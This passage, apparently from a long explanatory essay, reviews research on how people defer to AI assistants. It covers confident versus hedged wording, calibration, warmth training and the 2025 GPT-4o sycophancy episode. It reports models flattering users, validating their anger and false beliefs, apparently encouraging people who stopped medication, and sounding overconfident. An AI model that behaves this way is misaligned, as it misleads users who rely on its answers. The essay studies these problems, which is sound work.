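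A confident tone implies accuracy, and unearned confidence does the most harm when the advisor is weak. Suppose again that the user's estimates of painting time have an error spread of 20 hours, and that the assistant sounds so sure that the user assumes its spread is only 5. The user then gives its advice a weight of 0.94. If the assistant's real spread is 10 hours, the benchmark weight is 0.8 and the mistake hardly matters, because the spread of the final answer rises only from 8.9 hours to 9.5. But if the real spread is 40 hours, the benchmark weight is 0.2, and the final spread rises from about 18 hours to 38, far worse than the 20 hours the user would have had by ignoring the advice.

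### Confidence backfires when errors come to light

People don't trust confident advisors unconditionally. In an experiment described by The Psychologist, participants read testimony about a car accident and at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the hesitant one more credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, concluded that people judge whether a source's confidence matches its accuracy. In a later paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a source's calibration.

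It is sensible to lose more trust in a confident advisor than in an unsure one after the same errors. A well-calibrated advisor who is 95% sure of each answer would get five independent questions in a row wrong about once in three million attempts. One who is 30% sure would do so about 17% of the time. Five straight errors are therefore strong evidence that the first advisor is overconfident, but little evidence that the second is.

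In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100. Each participant had an advisor who was either 95% or 30% confident on average, and either always right or always wrong about the first five photographs. Participants saw the true weight after each of these. They rated confident advisors who had been wrong as less credible than unsure ones who had been wrong (2.23 versus 2.84 out of 5). Among advisors who had been right, the confident ones were rated slightly more credible (4.00 versus 3.67).

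Participants gave advice from accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and advice from inaccurate ones 0.54, while the advisor's confidence made no detectable difference. So when feedback was plentiful, overconfidence damaged an advisor's reputation without clearly changing how much people used the advice.

### Why the correction needs feedback

In a second experiment, Sah and colleagues varied the feedback given to 377 people doing a shorter version of the task. Some learned after each photograph how accurate the advisor had been, some never learned, and some could buy the information for one of their lottery tickets. The table shows the average weight on advice, combining accurate and inaccurate advisors.

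| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Free** | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| **For sale** | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| **None** | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Participants gave confident advisors statistically significantly more weight than less confident ones only when they could buy feedback or received none. Without feedback, they almost fully adopted the confident advisor's estimates, and gave accurate and inaccurate advisors nearly equal weight (0.77 and 0.79). Because the researchers had assigned confidence regardless of accuracy, confident advisors did not deserve the extra weight, though participants had no way of knowing this.

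People also checked confident advisors less. Those who could buy feedback had five chances and bought it 1.58 times on average when the advisor was unsure, but 0.63 times when it was confident. The correction that Tenney and colleagues described may therefore be slowest to start when an advisor is overconfident, because people see no reason to look for errors.

Users of AI assistants are usually closer to the second or third row of the table. They can often check an answer, but checking takes time, and they may never learn that a plausible answer was wrong. In the experiments on consistently wrong assistants, a bad record made the assistant less persuasive only when students saw the correct answers.

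### How sure language models sound

Users would need less feedback if language models sounded confident only when they were likely to be right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models available in 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. The models rarely expressed doubt or certainty unless asked. When asked, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and only 53% of the answers they gave with certainty were correct. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the paper's findings on how people read such phrases don't depend on the model.

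In an earlier version of the REL-A.I. trivia game, 25 people got questions about the capitals of little-known countries and again saw only the start of each reply. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that expressed certainty, nearly 90% of plain replies such as "The answer is...", and only about 10% of replies that expressed doubt. Leaving out a hedge therefore had about the same effect as claiming to be sure, at least among people who didn't know the answers.

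The researchers traced part of the models' overconfidence to training on human preferences. In the datasets they examined, people choosing between two texts tended to reject the one that expressed doubt, though they showed no preference for expressions of certainty over plain statements. A reward model, which scores answers during training, gave plain statements an average of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave out expressions of doubt, and users would take its plain statements as confident.

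A model may also have information about its own reliability that doesn't reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with people's estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal probability. With the models' default explanations, participants tended to overestimate accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

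Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers sounded unsure, people's estimates improved on both counts. The experiments probably exaggerate how far people overestimate models in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right.

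### Can people learn to discount an overconfident AI?

With feedback after every answer, people can learn when to trust an overconfident AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots, along with an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence as a percentage. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could judge whether the AI was right only from its stated confidence and what they had learned about it. It was right half the time. Participants initially accepted 62% of the wrong answers from an overconfident version of the AI. By the last ten of 50 rounds, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

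*Relying on the Unreliable* reported less encouraging results. In another version of the trivia game, participants learned after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on the AI. For one group of 25, the AI confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 questions, and after that was confident only when right. This group made the correct choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones. For another group, the AI hedged five right answers early on. That group made the correct choice 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

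The two experiments tested different kinds of overconfidence. Li and Steyvers's AI gave percentages that were too high but were still higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Participants only had to learn a stricter cut-off, such as accepting only answers above 75%. In the trivia game, the AI at first used the same confident phrases for right and wrong answers, so no cut-off could have worked. When its phrases later became reliable, participants had to abandon what they had learned.

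Calibration is whether an advisor's stated confidence matches its average accuracy, and discrimination is whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. People can learn from experience to correct for poor calibration fairly easily, but not for poor discrimination, because the advisor's confidence doesn't show which answers are right. Even an informative signal is hard to use if it is reversed. When Li and Steyvers made low confidence mean that the AI was probably right, 44% of participants never properly learned to use the signal.

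In real models, confidence is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests of whether models are more confident in their right answers to factual questions. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, a model is typically more confident in the right one about 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. A model that hedges whenever it is unsure will therefore hedge many correct answers and state some wrong ones confidently.

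### When confident wording does harm

To find out whether confident wording is harmful, researchers need to measure its effect on right and wrong answers separately. Suppose an assistant is right on a share a of two-option questions. Compared with hedged wording, confident wording raises the share of right answers that people accept by R, and the share of wrong answers that they accept by W. People's accuracy then changes by

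aR − (1 − a)W

Suppose confident wording makes people follow wrong answers more often by an amount W, and right answers more often by an amount R. If the assistant is right half the time, confident wording does harm overall whenever W is larger than R. If it is right 90% of the time, W has to be more than nine times as large as R, because people see so few wrong answers. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. A much smaller W could be enough to do harm when errors are more serious, as with questions about drug doses.

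Only some of the experiments measure both effects on what people accept. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and gave most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right. Some participants saw the AI's answers without hedges. For others, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." or the impersonal "It's not clear, but it seems...". Everyone could also use any other source.

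Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. They showed 210 people recordings of these games from the point of view of the person describing the piece, who usually couldn't see the AI's board. Participants decided whether to accept each move, undo it, give a clearer instruction or ask the AI to explain. In one group, the researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to add hedges only to wrong moves. In another, they added hedges when the model's estimates suggested it was unsure.

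The table shows how hedging changed the share of answers or moves that people accepted.

| Hedge | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim: "I'm not sure", placed at random** | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| **Kim: "It's not clear", placed at random** | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |
| **Poelitz: placed only on wrong moves** | 79% → 74% | 57% → 36% |
| **Poelitz: placed by the model's own uncertainty** | 79% → 60% | 57% → 50% |

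The rows for Kim and colleagues come from an exploratory analysis and compare hedged and unhedged answers within the same group. The rows for Poelitz and colleagues compare separate groups and include the moves that had no hedge. In the first three rows, hedging lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, so omitting the hedge was harmful by the simple test. In the last row, hedging seemed to do the opposite, but the differences from the group without hedges could be due to chance.

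Whether hedges help users also depends on how often the assistant is right. If the effects Kim and colleagues estimated stayed the same for a more accurate assistant, randomly placed "I'm not sure" hedges would stop helping once it was right about 74% of the time, and "It's not clear" hedges would stop helping at about 57%. Many assistants now do better than that on ordinary questions, so adding hedges at random could make their users less accurate.

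### Why random hedges helped in one experiment

Hedges placed at random improved judgement in the medical experiment, even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and they reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that began "I'm not sure", compared with 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. A search is more likely to change someone's mind when the AI is wrong, so even a random prompt to check can help.

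Hedging may also have made people more careful in general. People who saw "I'm not sure" on half the answers rejected 44% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, while those who never saw a hedge rejected 33% of wrong answers. The impersonal hedge didn't have this effect. Overall, people who saw the first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw none.

Still, people with no AI did at least as well, at 74%. Correct AI answers raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89%, but incorrect ones lowered it from 65% to 33%. This is strong evidence that people deferred too much, though most real search engines would be right more often than this one.

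The participants in the puzzle study had nothing to look up, so an unfounded hedge mostly lowered their confidence in a good move. When the model's own uncertainty triggered a hedge on a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. These cases were only a small part of the data, and the model's uncertainty was especially poor at predicting its errors in these games. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all its moves, so hedging identified wrong moves barely better than chance. A model whose uncertainty better predicts its errors should do better. The drop in acceptance may also be smaller in live use. Participants in the experiment got no replies from the AI, but a user who doesn't accept a correct move can ask about it, and the AI's explanation might reassure them.

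The most practical result in the puzzle study may be that people accepted fewer wrong moves when the AI described the chosen piece precisely, without any hedging. With the AI's usual message, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they weren't telling them apart. Adding the description lowered acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves at 79%. The AI seemed just as confident as before, at 86 out of 100. The description helped because people knew which piece they wanted and could notice a mismatch. An assistant can therefore sometimes reduce undue deference without sounding less sure, by giving users something they can check.

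A general disclaimer does neither of these things. In the event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, the instructions warned everyone that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. People who took the AI's advice still often failed to notice the missing step. The warning clearly wasn't enough, though the experiment can't show whether it helped a little, because everyone saw it.

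Well-placed hedges could also make people less willing to use a system again. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw "I'm not sure" on half the answers rated their willingness to use the system in future at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. The hedges had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people thought the system was. The impersonal hedges had no detectable effect on either rating, but they improved overall accuracy less, and their improvement could be due to chance.

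### The same sentence from two assistants

People judge how sure a sentence sounds partly by how the assistant usually talks. In one REL-A.I. experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play the trivia game with two agents. Both agents used the same 20 moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". One agent also gave ten certain replies, such as "I'm certain it's...", while the other gave ten doubtful ones.

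People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points less often when they came from the usually certain agent than from the usually doubtful one. For "I'm pretty sure it's...", the gap was about 20%. "Pretty sure" sounds like doubt from an agent that is normally certain and like a strong endorsement from one that is normally doubtful.

Participants rated the usually certain agent as more competent (3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45), yet relied less on the same words from it. This suggests that perceived competence alone doesn't decide deference. People used the agent's reputation as a standard for interpreting each phrase, rather than simply giving more weight to everything it said.

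People still relied far more on the certain agent overall, at about 67% averaged over all 30 replies, compared with 41% for the doubtful agent. They relied on 95% of the certain agent's most certain replies and only about 10% of the other agent's doubtful ones. More people were also willing to work with the certain agent again (74% compared with 40%). A developer who made a model sound more certain would therefore probably gain both users and reliance, even without improving the model's knowledge.

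Beliefs about what machines do well also changed how much people relied on the same wording. In an experiment with another 50 people, they relied on moderately confident replies 59% of the time for mathematics and 50% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a calculating machine. None of these results shows whether the extra reliance was justified, because participants never saw the answers.

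### Certainty, dominance and density of claims

People can mean at least three things when they call an assistant "assertive". An assistant that says "I'm certain it will take 60 hours" is expressing certainty. One that says "Leave the schedule to me" is being dominant, because it claims the right to decide. A third might fill its answer with claims, giving eight facts about drying times, primer and wall area, without expressing certainty or claiming authority. People may respond differently to each.

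The weight-guessing experiments come closest to isolating the effect of certainty, because the advisors gave only a weight range and a percentage, with no orders or explanations. Their confidence alone increased deference when feedback was missing.

Dominance can reduce deference. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), a social robot suggested answers to people doing difficult memory and attention tasks. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than as an authority, and when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. The researchers suggest that people may have doubted the robot's right to authority, seen it as domineering or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Doubts about its right to authority and concerns about autonomy have little to do with whether the robot knew the answer, so an advisor could seem competent and still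 lose influence by giving orders. However, a physical robot in a laboratory may provoke more resistance than text on a screen.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tended to be most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiments measured opinions on political issues, most of which have no correct answer, so they can't show how often the models led people into error. But they do suggest that a model can gain influence by making many factual claims, even when a growing share of them are false.

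Some of this influence is persuasion rather than deference. But few people can check a dozen facts during a conversation, so they may take the number of facts as a sign that the assistant knows the subject. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised people's confidence. The precise descriptions in the puzzle study had a better effect because they added only about five words, which people could compare with something they already knew.

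## What the findings imply for designing a model's character

Developers decide how friendly, agreeable and confident they want an assistant to be, but training doesn't always produce what they intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports complaints from Reddit users that the model seemed to cheer on people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

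OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release.

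### OpenAI's written rules

The update broke a rule that OpenAI had already published. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the update as an example of a model failing to do so.

The rule comes from the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. The table summarises some of the defaults in the October 2025 version and what it takes to change them.

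| Topic | Default behaviour | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy** | State the same facts whatever the user believes, and give constructive criticism | An explicit instruction |
| **Honesty** | Don't mislead the user, even with a white lie | An explicit instruction |
| **Warmth** | Be friendly and kind without being saccharine | An instruction or the context |
| **Formality** | Sound like a colleague, not a close friend | An instruction or the context |
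| **Uncertainty** | Express doubt when it should affect what the user does | An instruction or the context |
| **Style of refusal** | Briefly explain the limit, then help as far as is safe | An instruction or the context |

Users can therefore change the assistant's manner just by how they write, but they have to ask openly to change its stance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a shift in truthfulness or objectivity should be visible to the user.

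OpenAI seems to put its default for expressing uncertainty in the wrong group. It treats these expressions much like tone, although confident wording can lead people to accept wrong answers. The honesty rule partly addresses this problem, because under it models should also be open about how confident they are.

Newer OpenAI models follow the Model Spec more closely. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models on 596 short conversations and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover everything from safety to writing style, so they don't measure how sycophantic either model is. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them.

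### Training models to sound warmer

Manner and stance are easier to separate in a document than in a model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama) to sound warmer and found that all five became less accurate.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. They told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

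Next, they compared the original and warm models on four sets of questions with verifiable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

| Question set | What it tests | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| **MedQA** | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| **TruthfulQA** | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| **Disinfo** | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
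| **TriviaQA** | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The average increase in Ibrahim and colleagues' main analysis was 7.4 percentage points, well below the 10 to 30 points reported in their abstract. A summary with the same title by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and treat the idea as plausible.

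The gap in error rates between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user said. It grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when they added one expressing admiration for the model or deference to it. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points with both a wrong belief and an emotional statement, compared with 6.8 with neither.

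Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

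In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on a new style did not by itself make models much less accurate. The researchers also told the same three models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell in some cases, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after warmth training.

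These findings don't show that greetings make a model less accurate. The warm replies also contained validating language, which is close to agreement, so the models may have learned to go along with people as well as to sound friendly. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o had softened corrections in some of the others, the models would have learned to do the same. All five models date from 2024, and large developers may use more sophisticated training. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

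### How lost accuracy adds to undue deference

Users would have good reason to give these warm models less weight, since they are less accurate. But in the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people seemed to give the chatbot more weight when it was warm. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer from it were about twice as high.

The two effects would add to each other. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, and people accept 60% of them, or 12. If warmth training adds 7.4 wrong answers, people will accept about 16, even if they are no more deferential than before. If the warm tone also doubles the odds of acceptance, the share they accept rises to 75%, or about 21 wrong answers.

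Warmth training can also make an assistant's agreement less informative. If it led the candid assistant in the exterior paint example to agree with 41% of wrong choices instead of 30%, the user would be right 77% of the time when the assistant agreed, instead of 82%. A user who had learned to trust the assistant before the change would have no way of knowing about the drop.

### A friendly manner with an independent stance

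The experiments on tone and agreement suggest that an assistant can be friendly as long as it still corrects its users. Greetings and praise mostly left decisions unchanged, but people did worse when an assistant endorsed their mistakes. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them. OpenAI wants the assistant to be sympathetic but admit that it can't predict her response. It classes a comforting reply that promises forgiveness as a violation.

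One drawback is lower ratings, since users trusted Naveed and Fain's candid assistant less than the default one. The other is that developers may not be able to train a friendly manner without changing the model's stance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they leave open whether either method would work. Until someone shows that one does, a neutral tone seems safer where mistakes have serious consequences, because the cold style did not consistently reduce accuracy.

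A developer could also adapt the tone to the task, with a neutral assistant for tax questions and a warm one for grief. This is sensible, but people rarely keep facts and feelings in separate conversations. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may want both comfort and correct information about a drug. Warmth training also reduced accuracy most when users were sad. An assistant that becomes warmer when a user is upset therefore needs testing on factual questions from upset users as well as on ordinary questions.

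### Confidence matched to accuracy

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ordering is reasonable, but it doesn't determine when to hedge, because the assistant doesn't know in advance whether its answer is right.

The earlier formula for the effect of confident wording, in which R and W are the increases in acceptance of right and wrong answers, can supply a rule if we allow for some mistakes being worse than others. Let a now be the chance that a particular answer is right. If accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one, then confident wording is worthwhile when

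aR > c(1 − a)W

If R and W are equal, this simplifies to a > c/(1 + c). For a trivia question with c = 1, the assistant should sound sure whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For a drug dose with c = 19, it should sound sure only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. Under OpenAI's guidance, models should similarly express more doubt when they are less certain and when a mistake would do more harm.

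Models will hedge some right answers because they can't perfectly tell which of their answers are wrong. OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This makes conversations more natural but may make it harder for people to learn how far to trust the assistant. The stricter cut-off that people learned in Li and Steyvers's experiment is harder to apply to "I'm pretty sure" than to a percentage.

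### Refusals that give a reason

OpenAI asks its models to say briefly why they can't fully answer a request and then offer whatever help is safe. If the user has made a harmful purpose clear, the models should simply refuse. They should avoid preaching in both cases. This approach is more open than the deliberately vague replies that Zheng and colleagues recommended. Users may like it less, but they can tell that the answer is incomplete.

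The Model Spec slightly weakens this openness by telling the assistant to answer as if it didn't know when even a refusal would reveal dangerous or confidential information. In OpenAI's example, a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, and the assistant replies that it isn't aware of any such use. OpenAI says these cases are extremely unlikely in normal use, and the reason for the exception is clear. But an assistant's "I don't know" makes its other answers more credible only if people can take it at face value.

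Without evidence that refusals add weight to an assistant's later advice, the case for brief, reasoned ones rests on honesty and usefulness.

### Letting users choose a personality

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. It promised a choice of several default personalities. This would let someone who finds emojis irritating turn them off without imposing that taste on everyone else.

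Each personality needs its own accuracy tests. When Ibrahim and colleagues told models to be warm without retraining them, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. A setting that seems to affect only tone could therefore change the answers too.

People may also choose a personality for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Most participants in earlier experiments preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood. If users can choose between a "supportive" and a "direct" personality, those who most need correction may be the least likely to choose the one that would correct them. Developers can reduce this problem by varying only the personalities' manner, so that the supportive one points out the same mistakes as the direct one.

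### Warning people about sycophancy

In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in a chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on how they saw their own quarrels. Warning labels are cheaper than retraining a model, and legislators have shown interest in them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite bills in California and New York in connection with proposals for such labels.

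The two sycophancy warnings could still reduce how right people feel by a small but worthwhile amount. Their confidence intervals allow a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided before the experiment to treat effects below 0.15 as too small to matter. For willingness to make amends, the confidence interval for the strongest warning ruled out a benefit of 0.15.

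The warnings also made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. If people did use it less, warnings might reduce sycophancy's influence over time, even if they don't protect people during a conversation. This is speculative because the experiment measured intentions to return, not actual use.

The bigger problem with labels is that the developer knows the assistant is sycophantic and leaves the user to correct for it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions that help people think through their situation. They did not test these changes. The questions could be slanted. An assistant that asks only what the other person did wrong would still be taking the user's side.

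### Why ratings reward the wrong behaviour

The GPT-4o update shows why user satisfaction is a risky target for training. People usually rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. A user who is told that 40 hours is a realistic estimate can give a thumbs-up weeks before the job overruns.

An example shows how much this delay can matter. Suppose a user's estimate is wrong. If people rate the assistant straight away, 80% approve when it agrees and 60% approve when it corrects them. Among people who learn the truth before rating, 20% approve of the agreement and 90% of the correction. If a share f of people learn the truth in time, correcting them earns better ratings when

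0.6(1 − f) + 0.9f > 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2f

This holds when f is above about 22%. Below that, training on ratings favours the assistant that endorses the mistake, even though people who know the truth strongly prefer the other one.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with questions like the paint job, where people eventually find out whether the advice was good. It will help less when people never discover the mistake, or blame it on something else. For example, someone who loses a friend after an AI encouraged them not to apologise may still feel that the AI understood them.

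Ratings can still show that an assistant is rude, confusing or unhelpful, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A high rating is much weaker evidence that the advice was good.

### Testing reliance on right and wrong answers

A developer could test directly whether people follow an assistant when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Participants would answer questions with known answers, see the assistant's answers, and then keep or change their own. The table shows invented results for two versions of an assistant, both of which are right 80% of the time.

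| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rating out of 5** | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| **Answers accepted overall** | 88% | 76% |
| **Right answers accepted** | 90% | 85% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 80% | 40% |
| **Right answers rejected, per 100 questions** | 8 | 12 |
| **Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions** | 16 | 8 |

Version A has better ratings, and people follow it more often, so it would look better on most product dashboards. But its users wrongly accept or reject its advice on 24 of every 100 questions, compared with 20 for version B. If accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, version B's advantage is even larger.

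The two versions of the model should generate their own answers. Giving both the same prepared answers would let researchers isolate the effect of tone on deference, but they would miss any loss of accuracy from warmth training. Some questions should include a user's false belief or expression of sadness, because the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found barely showed up on standard knowledge tests.

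This kind of test is slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up ratings, and it doesn't work for questions without a correct answer. For personal advice, a developer could instead describe the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each person's side. If the assistant tells each person that they were right, its answer depends on who is asking rather than on what happened. This check needs no human participants, but it doesn't measure how much the advice would influence people.

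### Are users entitled to the manner they prefer?

Many people would object to a developer making an assistant less pleasant for users' own good. People can choose a friend or a doctor partly for their manner, and it seems patronising to deny them the same choice with software. Comfort is also a benefit in itself. Someone who wants encouragement before a difficult conversation can reasonably prefer a warm assistant to a curt one.

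The evidence on tone supports this objection, because a friendly manner rarely changed what people decided. Users don't seem to want endless flattery either, since making Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot more sycophantic didn't make people more eager to use it again. So a developer who gives a model a warm manner isn't necessarily catering to a desire to hear falsehoods.

The argument is harder to extend to stance. Someone who asks whether 40 hours is realistic wants an estimate, and enjoying the answer "yes" doesn't mean they would choose a false one. OpenAI handles this by requiring an explicit request. In one of its examples, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides, and the assistant agrees to present things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. That user at least knows they are getting one side.

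The findings on warning labels suggest that knowing about the slant may not protect users from it, but adults can usually take risks with their own opinions. This argument is weaker when the consequences fall on someone else. If an assistant persuades a user that they owe nobody an apology, the person waiting for one never agreed to that risk.

Users who choose a friendly personality assume that the choice affects only the model's manner. They have not agreed to an extra seven wrong answers in every hundred, and they have no practical way to discover them. A developer that wants to respect their choice has to check that the friendly version still gets the same questions right.
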